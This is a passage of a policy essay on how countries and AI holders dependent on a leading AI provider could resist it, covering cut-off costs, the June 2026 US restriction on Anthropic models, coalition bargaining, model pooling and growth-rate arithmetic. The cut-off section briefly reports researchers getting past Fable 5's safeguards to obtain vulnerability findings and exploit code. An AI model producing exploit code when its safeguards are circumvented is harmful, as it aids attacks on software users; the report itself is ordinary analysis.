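An AI provider can be a hub of this kind, because its customers send it their documents, code and plans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for one model, Fable 5, to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. An aspiring dominant actor with similar records could see which customers were preparing to leave.

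### What a cut-off would cost

The damage depends on what the leader supplies.

| Layer | What the customer loses | When the loss begins to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New computing capacity (chips it already owns keep working) | After months |
| Cloud computing | The machines its systems run on, and perhaps its data | At once |
| Model access | A model that runs on the leader's computers | At once |
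| Updates | Improvements and security fixes for software it runs itself | After weeks or months |
| Tools built on one model | Reliability, since the tools may work badly with another model | When it changes models |

Chips take the longest to replace. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, already knew how to make them when it announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, but it didn't begin volume production there until late 2024.

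A single cloud customer can move much faster. The EU's Data Act generally gives providers 30 days to complete a move after at most two months' notice, or up to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible. But Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that less than 1% of cloud customers switch each year.

Switching providers is much harder for a whole continent. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the EU relies on non-EU countries for 70% of its cloud computing. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan is part of a package targeting about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not confirmed who will pay.

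A customer can often switch its software to another company's model within hours, if another company sells one that is good enough. But in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the Carnegie fellow estimates that building a comparable model would cost a group of allied democracies something like $500 billion over four years.

Losing updates or rebuilding tools would disrupt some organisations far more than others, so a single estimate would not be useful. A firm that uses AI to summarise emails can change models in an afternoon, but a hospital that has spent a year testing one model for diagnosis would have to test its replacement as well.

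### Why customers comply

A customer resists only if it expects to gain more by resisting than it expects to lose by being cut off. This can be written as

*p* × *V* > *q* × (*m* × *t* + *s*)

where *p* is how much the customer's resistance raises the chance of stopping the leader, *V* is what stopping the leader is worth to it, and *q* is the chance that the leader cuts it off. The customer then loses *m* each month for the *t* months it needs to switch, plus a one-off cost *s*.

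Suppose *V* is 100 and the customer's resistance raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so its expected gain is 20. If it resists, there is an 80% chance that the leader cuts it off. It would then lose 6 a month for the six months it needs to switch providers, and spend another 4 on the switch. Its expected loss is 32, so it complies. If it could switch in two months, the expected loss would be about 13 and it would resist. Preparing an alternative in advance can therefore change a customer's decision even if the customer never uses it.

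Customers may all comply with a dominant AI provider's demand even when they could defeat it by refusing together. Suppose the provider tells its seven customers to stop using other suppliers. Complying costs each customer 15 and earns the provider 7 per customer. Cutting off a customer costs that customer 40 and the provider 10 in lost profit. If the provider excuses one customer, the others will stop complying too, so it must either cut off everyone who refuses or drop the demand.

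If one customer refuses, the leader loses 10 by cutting it off but still earns 42 from the other six. If two refuse, it loses 20 and earns 35. If three refuse, it loses 30 and earns only 28, so it does better to drop the demand, which would save the seven customers 105 in total. But a customer that expects fewer than two others to refuse will comply, because it would lose 15 by complying and 40 by being cut off.

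The leader might accept a small loss to discourage later refusals, so in practice the customers might need four or five. The next demand would also be harder to resist, because by then the customers would have dropped their other suppliers.

### The cut-off of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, would join the project. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists many of the countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

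On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models with the same underlying system. It provided Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and put Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, on general sale.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called the order the first export control to target specific AI models.

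Some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept the older preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those left without access.

The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem.

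Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) noted that, ten days before the cut-off, President Trump had signed an order under which the government would vet advanced models if their developers agreed to take part.

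On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had by then added a safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, advance copies of its threat reports and computing capacity for joint research. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) confirmed ENISA's access only on 10 September.

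Nothing in the episode suggests that the US government was trying to dominate its allies. The order also hurt an American company and its American customers, and it lasted less than three weeks. But it showed that a government with authority over a provider can cut off users in dozens of countries within hours, and that the provider may be unable to prevent it. A holder that trusts its AI supplier must therefore also consider the government that has authority over that supplier.

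The order hurt the United States partly because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. With better identity checks, cutting off only foreign users would do the country less harm, so a threat to do it would be more believable.

### How the allies responded

Politicians in many countries objected to the cut-off, but their governments bargained separately. Britain sought an exemption, but a source cited in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gave it "zero chance" of special treatment. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the EU held its own talks with the White House. Security experts were more united. Within a week, more than 100 of them from the United States and allied countries had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German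 Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Some governments also reduced their dependence on American software. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart also changed supplier. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to handle more of its national security data on its own systems, while businesses keep using American ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The joint European laboratory announced in December is a step toward that.

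However, Europe has not tried to do without American AI. ENISA was already testing OpenAI's newest models before it received Mythos 5. The Commission's proposals, published nine days before the cut-off, would require only about 10% of cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European control.

Hirschman later thought his early work had made dependence look too permanent. In a 1978 article, he argued that a dependent country often puts more effort into escaping than the dominant country puts into keeping it dependent, because the dominant country has many other concerns. The European reaction supports his claim about motivation, but the escape will take years, and an AI leader might need the dependence to last only one year.

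### Leverage over the leader

American AI developers depend on other countries too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest.

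China has used such a position effectively against the United States. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But China acted alone and could withstand American retaliation better than most middle powers.

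Cutting off hardware also works much more slowly than cutting off a model. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had, at least until they needed parts or repairs. If memory shipments stopped, production of new AI chips would end once stocks ran out, but the leader would keep the chips it had already installed.

In the example of the twelve, the leader's capacity grows from 40 to 60 over a year. An embargo that took effect after three months would hold it at 45, well below the coalition's 60. If the embargo took effect only after nine months, the leader would have 55, and the coalition would lose its advantage if a single member stayed out.

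The United States can retaliate against the suppliers, because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego and chip factories everywhere use American equipment and design software. If the Netherlands threatened to stop selling machines, Washington could also offer a separate deal that guaranteed AI access to the Netherlands alone. The Netherlands would then keep selling the machines, and the other allies would be no better off.

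A leader that sells AI also needs buyers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the June order gave foreign customers a reason not to rely on American AI for the long term. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to become less dependent later. The need for buyers restrains a leader much less if it can earn more by using its best AI than by selling it.

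Customers can also fall back on open-weight models. These trail the frontier by some months, but for many jobs the difference is small. Anthropic examined the Amazon report and found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In the earlier calculation, a fallback that cut the customer's monthly loss from 6 to 2 would help as much as cutting the switching time from six months to two, and either change would be enough for the customer to resist.

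Open models might eventually remove the chokepoint at the model layer, though not the one at the chip layer. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes a possible market in which capable models become cheap to train and run and resemble medicines whose patents have expired.

### Four scenarios for middle powers

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) argues that the best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the *frontier premium*, which is how far the leading systems outperform open-source models and cheap substitutes.

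| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for anyone who depends on a leader. In it, one company or a small group develops systems that others can't easily copy, and the gap between American and Chinese AI grows quickly. The United States then has a motive and the means to keep the best systems to itself. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of this in the June restrictions. They suggest that some middle powers should find a place in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

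If the premium is large but progress is slow, a cut-off still harms the customer, though it has longer to find another supplier and the leader takes longer to outgrow a coalition. If the premium is small, losing the leader's model matters little, because a cheap one will do nearly as well. Countries then gain more from using AI widely than from securing access to the best system.

A country can't be sure which of these worlds it will be in, and it may move from one to another. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore favour steps that help in several scenarios, and think leverage over the supply chain is valuable in almost all of them. Heavy use of a single American model is riskier, because it would do little harm while the premium was small but could leave the country badly exposed if the premium grew.

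### Forethought's plan

Forethought offers middle powers a plan for something close to Chokepoint World. The plan assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence first and that the United States could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. Forethought argues that the United States can't be sure of beating China, so for now it needs its allies' chips and support. It recommends that middle powers help the United States and insist on frontier AI in return.

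To secure that access, they should host data centres for American developers, invest in those companies, use their models widely and support American foreign policy. They should also build a relationship with China, so that they can credibly threaten to send chips and chipmaking equipment there if Washington shuts them out. Later they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its word.

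If this fails, the plan's second stage is to demand that superintelligent AI refuse to help any country crush the others. Forethought admits that a truly binding version would require the United States to permanently hand military and political power to AI, which Americans might consider insane. Other countries would also find such an arrangement very hard to verify.

Forethought's most questionable advice is to use American models widely. It reasons that a company will be less willing to cut off a bigger customer, which is true, but the customer also becomes more dependent on the company. A country that provides 2% of a developer's revenue while running half its public services on that developer's models is in much the same position as Bulgaria in 1938, which depended on trade with Germany far more than Germany depended on trade with Bulgaria. It would be safer to use several providers and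 keep an open-weight model ready for essential services.

A country that hosts data centres could seize them, but hosting would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because the order applied to foreigners wherever they were. A government could also threaten to turn to China, but carrying out that threat might only replace one dominant provider with another.

The plan also depends on allies acting together, but each would be tempted to accept its own guarantee of access and leave the others to make the threats. They would have to agree fairly soon, because the United States will need them less as its lead grows.

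## Whether many lagging AI systems can match one frontier system

The twelve holders outweigh the leader by 60 to 40 only if they get as much useful work out of each unit of computing capacity as the leader does. Their systems are about six months behind. If those systems get two-thirds as much work out of each unit, the two sides tie at 40. On some tasks the holders would lose much less than a third by using older systems, but on others no number of older systems would be enough.

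### Votes and repeated tries

Suppose 25 AI systems answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one system's error doesn't make another's more likely. The majority will be right about 85% of the time. Matching a frontier system that is right 90% of the time would take 41 such systems, and matching one that is right 99% of the time would take about 130.

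The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. It also works in reverse. If each of the 25 systems is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and adding more systems lowers that figure further. A coalition therefore can't rely on votes to answer questions that mislead most of its systems.

Other tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a test, have answers that are easy to check, so one success is enough. If a system succeeds on 2% of its tries, 100 independent tries will produce at least one success about 87% of the time. But more tries don't help with a task that none of the systems can do.

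An average success rate can hide tasks that a system never solves. Suppose a system succeeds on 4% of its tries at half of the tasks and never succeeds at the other half. Its average is still 2%, but 100 tries at each task would solve only 49% of the tasks, and a million tries would solve 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the general rule that the share of problems a model can never solve limits what more tries can achieve.

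The leader can also make many tries. If the twelve holders make 60 independent tries, each with a 2% chance of success, they succeed at least once about 70% of the time. A leader that makes 40 tries at 10% each succeeds at least once more than 98% of the time.

### Shared errors

Real AI systems make correlated errors because their developers train them on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's answers. Suppose that on half of all questions the 25 systems all give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, and that on the other half they err independently. The majority is then right about 72% of the time instead of 85%, and adding more systems could never raise that above 80%.

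*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

Forecasts from different AI models also tend to share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. If equally good forecasters all have errors with correlation *r*, averaging any number of them is never better than averaging 1/*r* independent ones. This limit is 1.3 forecasters at a correlation of 0.77 and five at 0.2.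 If twelve holders ask similar models whether the leader is dangerous, their combined answers may therefore be little more reliable than one model's answer.

Better models may not fix the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors as each other.

Repeated tries by one system are correlated too. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models from before and after September 2024 on 350 hard programming problems. The earlier models solved 3.8% of the problems per try and 7.0% within ten tries, whereas ten independent tries would have solved 19.6%. The later models solved 27.6% in a single try, though they also used more computation per try. Ten tries is not many, but the earlier models mostly failed on the same problems each time, and more tries of the same kind would not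 quickly change that.

### Pools and teams in experiments

Combining several systems works best on search tasks. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), models looked for 717 known errors in research papers. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5% of them. Six open-weight models together found 73% (526), while GPT-6 Astra alone found 77% (555). Pooling closed most of the gap, but a coalition would also have to separate the real errors from six models' false alarms.

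In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where information was missing from the paper. The systems included frontier models, so a leader with access to its rivals' models could also gain from pooling them.

Pooling helps less when the task is to make a judgment. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared models' predictions about new ventures with the ventures' actual outcomes. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes. The averaged predictions of the three best models had a correlation of about 0.69, and larger groups that included weaker models did worse.

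The best evidence that a coalition could match a frontier system comes from Fugu, a model that the Tokyo company Sakana AI trained to divide work among other companies' models and combine the results. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes Fugu's stronger version as level with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on various tests, although it could not call on either model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult programming test, it scored 73.7%, and the best of the three models it was compared with scored 69.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it led by only 50.0% to 49.8%.

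The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes an early user, the AI researcher Ethan Mollick, whose coding tests took 30 minutes and gave worse results than Fable's. In August, Sakana AI said in *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* that the update beat Fable 5 at complex coding and reasoning. But Fugu's performance depends on the models it can call, and those in its benchmark tests included Claude Opus, made by Fable's developer. A coalition might lose access to the leader's older models along with its newest.

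Teams also use more computing than single models, and many experiments have ignored this difference. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies of AI agents that communicate with each other. Many of the teams' apparent successes came from comparing them with a single model's one quick answer. Against a single model that had several tries or a matched computing budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not score higher in 74% of 474 comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average may understate how well teams perform.

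A larger budget doesn't always help a team either. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times as much compute as a single agent only matched its performance. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found better results for teams. With similar compute, debate between agents scored 1.3 points higher than a vote over one model's repeated answers, and a method in which models build on each other's answers scored 2.7 points higher.

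Most of these experiments used the same or similar models on both sides. They are evidence that splitting computing capacity among many agents rarely helps by itself, but they don't measure how far a team of older models falls behind a newer one.

Communication helps more when the participants know different things. For example, one AI holder might know the leader's chip orders, and another might know its electricity use. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) adds that teams become more competitive when a single agent can't make good use of all the information it has.

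Even then, discussion can fail to use what the participants know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model different parts of the evidence for a question with four possible answers. After debating, they were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. A better model might debate better, but this result suggests that the holders should put their evidence in one place if they trust each other enough.

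### Numbers against quality in a fight

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of combat. In the first, each fighter can engage only one opponent at a time, as in a line of swordsmen. Under this model, called the *linear law*, a side's strength is its number of fighters multiplied by how effective each one is.

In the second, every fighter can shoot at any opponent, so the larger side can concentrate its fire. The leader has *L* fighters left, each destroying opponents at rate *l*, and the coalition has *C* fighters left, each destroying opponents at rate *c*. The coalition loses *lL* fighters per unit of time and the leader loses *cC*, so *cC*² − *lL*² stays constant during the battle. By this *square law*, a side's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters.

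Suppose the leader has 100 drones and the coalition has 300, but each of the leader's drones is five times as effective. Under the linear law, the leader's strength is 5 × 100 = 500 against the coalition's 300, and the leader wins with 40 drones left. Under the square law, the leader's strength is 5 × 100² = 50,000 against the coalition's 300² = 90,000, and the coalition wins with 200 drones left.

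Numbers help the coalition this much only if its members fight together. If its drones arrive in three groups of 100, the leader defeats each group in turn, even under the square law, and finishes with about 63 drones. Qin gained a similar advantage by fighting its rivals one at a time.

J. H. Engel showed in 1954 that Lanchester's square law fitted the battle of Iwo Jima well, but in 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes found that no simple version of Lanchester's laws fitted the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes well.

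The laws are even less suitable for cyberattacks, because they assume that each side wears the other down at a steady rate. An attacker who finds an unknown flaw in popular software can use it against thousands of machines at once, with almost no extra effort, until their owners fix it. 300 weaker systems that all miss the flaw are no more useful than one. The best single result matters most here, as in Hirshleifer's best-shot case.

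Economic rivals don't usually destroy each other's workers or machines. In some markets, a slightly better product can win all the customers, while in others many companies can make money with products of different quality.

### Training one model together

The holders could combine their chips to train a better system instead of combining the answers of many lagging ones. Chips that train a model together normally exchange huge amounts of data after every step, which is difficult over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 in the ordinary way would take 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

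Researchers have reduced this problem by having each group of chips train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing what it has learned, and by compressing the data it shares. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the result is somewhat worse. Going from one group to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing capacity. If the twelve holders lost a third of their 60 units this way, they would effectively have 40, the same as the leader.

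At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier training runs. Their computation had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is technically possible, but doubts that such projects can gather enough chips this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, had enough capacity at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days.

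*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train, with results competitive with models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 participants, mostly using consumer chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days.

Agora's method could also help a coalition stay together. Each participant holds only part of the model, so a member that accepted a side deal from the leader couldn't leave with the whole model. The remaining members would still have to replace the computing capacity that member had supplied.

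States and companies that already own data centres have an easier task, because they can connect a few large sites with fast cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The bigger problem is that the other side may own most of the chips. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. If an American leader could command all of it, the rest of the world would have about a third as much.

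### A joint allied model

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a frontier model built by a group of democracies would cost $500 billion over four years. He breaks down the estimate and warns that his figures could be off by a lot.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
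| Staff, including about 3,000 technical employees | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing capacity until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy, electricity grids and the use of foreign AI agents | $16 billion |

Leicht's total for the joint project works out to about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. He points out that those companies also have to serve billions of customers, which the project wouldn't need to do at first. But his total is several hundred times the initial funding of the European laboratory, EFAI.

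Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. Britain, Japan and South Korea might prefer to keep their arrangements with Washington. Washington could also offer members data centres and exemptions from export controls if they leave. To prevent this, Leicht would have members irreversibly commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, which would work like the bond in the example with A, B and C.

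The project would also need American chips. If Washington blocked their sale, the members would hold back chipmaking machines and materials, as well as memory chips if South Korea joined. Leicht hopes Nvidia would then lobby for the sales to continue. He calls this a highly risky bet because it would use up some of the members' best leverage.

If things went well, the project might have a model a few months behind the frontier soon after its first data centres opened, and a frontier model about two years after its launch. That would be too late for the twelve holders, who have one year. Leicht himself doubts that governments would pay for it, and the large sum for keeping the support of voters and industries suggests that money isn't the only obstacle.

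He is equally doubtful about cheaper projects that aim to stay a few months behind the leader. These rely on studying and imitating the best public models, which becomes harder if the leader keeps its best models secret. He also argues that being second does not help if those models give the leader a decisive advantage.

### What resistance needs parity

Leicht's argument is convincing for contests in which the best system wins everything, but many forms of resistance are not like that.

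| What the holders want to do | How good their AI must be |
|---|---|
| Win a race to invent a decisive weapon | Equal to the leader's, or very close |
| Replace the leader's services | Good enough for each customer's work |
| Check the leader's proofs, code or accounts | Often somewhat behind the leader's |
| Keep courts and payment systems running after a cut-off | An older model may do |
| Withhold chips, sue, strike or vote | They may not need AI at all |

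Checking work is often easier than producing it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) brought several smaller open models up to the level of frontier models by giving them a set of narrow instructions, each for a different way of checking a proof. The errors that matter most may also be the easiest to find. In *K2-Horizon*, GLM-5.3 found 42 of the 47 serious errors, only three fewer than GPT-6 Astra, although it was far behind overall. However, this kind of checking requires access to the leader's work, which a leader with something to hide would refuse.

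A coalition can also deter a leader that it would probably not defeat. Suppose control over the others is worth 500 to the leader, and an attempt to take it would succeed 90% of the time but cause the leader losses of 100 either way. The attempt is then worth 350 on average. If resistance lowered the chance of success to 60% and raised those losses to 310, the leader would end up 10 worse off on average by trying, even though it would still be more likely to succeed than fail.

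This wouldn't stop a leader that is willing to accept any loss to gain control, or one that doesn't believe the others will resist. The holders also need to be able to inflict these losses while the leader still depends on their labour or chips.

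## Faster growth by the leader and the time left to respond

Suppose the other AI holders together start with three times the leader's capability, but the leader's capability doubles every four months and theirs doubles every six. After a year, the leader's capability has grown eightfold and theirs fourfold, so their advantage has halved from three times the leader's capability to 1.5 times. At these rates it halves every 12 months and is gone about 19 months after the start.

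No coalition can use all of its nominal capability, because some holders stay out and others need most of their AI for their own work. If the coalition can use only 60%, it starts with 1.8 times the leader's capability and has about 10 months before the leader catches up. If it negotiates for a year, it will have nine-tenths of the leader's capability.

More generally, if the others start with *R* times the leader's capability and can use a share *u* of it, and if the leader's capability doubles every *a* months and theirs every *b* months, the number of months they have is

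log₂(*u* × *R*) ÷ (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

| Leader doubles every | Others double every | Time left if they can use everything | Time left if they can use 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | No limit | No limit |
| 5 months | 6 months | 48 months | 25 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 19 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 2 months | 3 months | 10 months | 5 months |

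When the leader and the other holders grow at the same rate, the others keep their advantage however long they negotiate, though free-riding and side payments can still defeat them. If they cannot use at least a third of their strength, they are too weak from the start.

In the last row, everyone's AI improves twice as fast as in the original example. The leader still grows one and a half times as fast as the others, but the others have half as long to respond. Qin took 99 years to outgrow its six rivals combined, which left them plenty of time to try new alliances after earlier ones failed.

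### What makes a lead grow or shrink

A leader pulls away if being ahead helps it make further gains, an effect economists call *increasing returns*. In AI, the most important source of this effect is probably the use of AI to do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Rivals can get similar help by renting the leader's model, but not if the leader keeps its best model in-house.

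Companies also use revenue to buy computing capacity, which helps them make better models that bring in more revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it had been growing eightfold a year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so companies in the same market can grow at very different rates.

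Customers provide data too. When they accept, correct or reject an AI's work, the provider can learn from their responses and, where its terms allow, train the next model on them. This advantage is probably smaller, since another correction of a common mistake adds little once the provider has many.

However, copying a discovery usually takes less effort than making it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of the model's performance against the computing it used, and even this graph made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

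Rivals can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the think tank's Chris McGuire explains that a company may query the other model millions of times to do this. The company can then skip a significant part, but not all, of an enormously expensive training process.

People also carry ideas between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California law voids most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

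Diminishing returns also help followers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each new improvement costs the leader more than the last, a follower that copies the earlier ones can move faster for the same money.

A leader could stop selling its best model to prevent distillation, but it would lose revenue and data from customers. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AI systems replaced the staff who know the secrets. Others could therefore find it harder to catch up just as the leader's research speeds up.

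### The gap in late 2026

If progress is steady and rivals stay the same number of months behind, they are growing as fast as the leader. Raschka (2026) measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a common index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

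The lag has not steadily grown. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic once predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Public models provide little support for that prediction so far.

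The gap is wider in hacking, which may matter more in a conflict. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts China's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, 6-7 months behind. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a July assessment by the British and American governments, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

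New abilities still spread quickly. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Five months after Anthropic announced it, the company's researchers found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

In July, McGuire estimated that Chinese AI was six to eight months behind American AI, but thought China was becoming more reliant on American technology to stay that close. The White House said that Kimi K3's developer had used banned American chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from American laboratories. If the United States could cut off both, the lag might grow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended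 up in China.

The leader's advantage in capability can also grow while the follower's lag in months stays constant. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task the system completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In early 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 METR's estimate was about 3.6 months. If a follower is 93 days behind on this measure, the leader's time horizon is about 1.35 times the follower's at the older pace and about 1.8 times at the newer one.

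The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. The stable doubling time is reassuring because the time a coalition has to respond depends on growth rates.

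Better methods account for much of the progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. A leader might therefore pull away without a visible surge in chip purchases.

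### How much AI speeds up AI research

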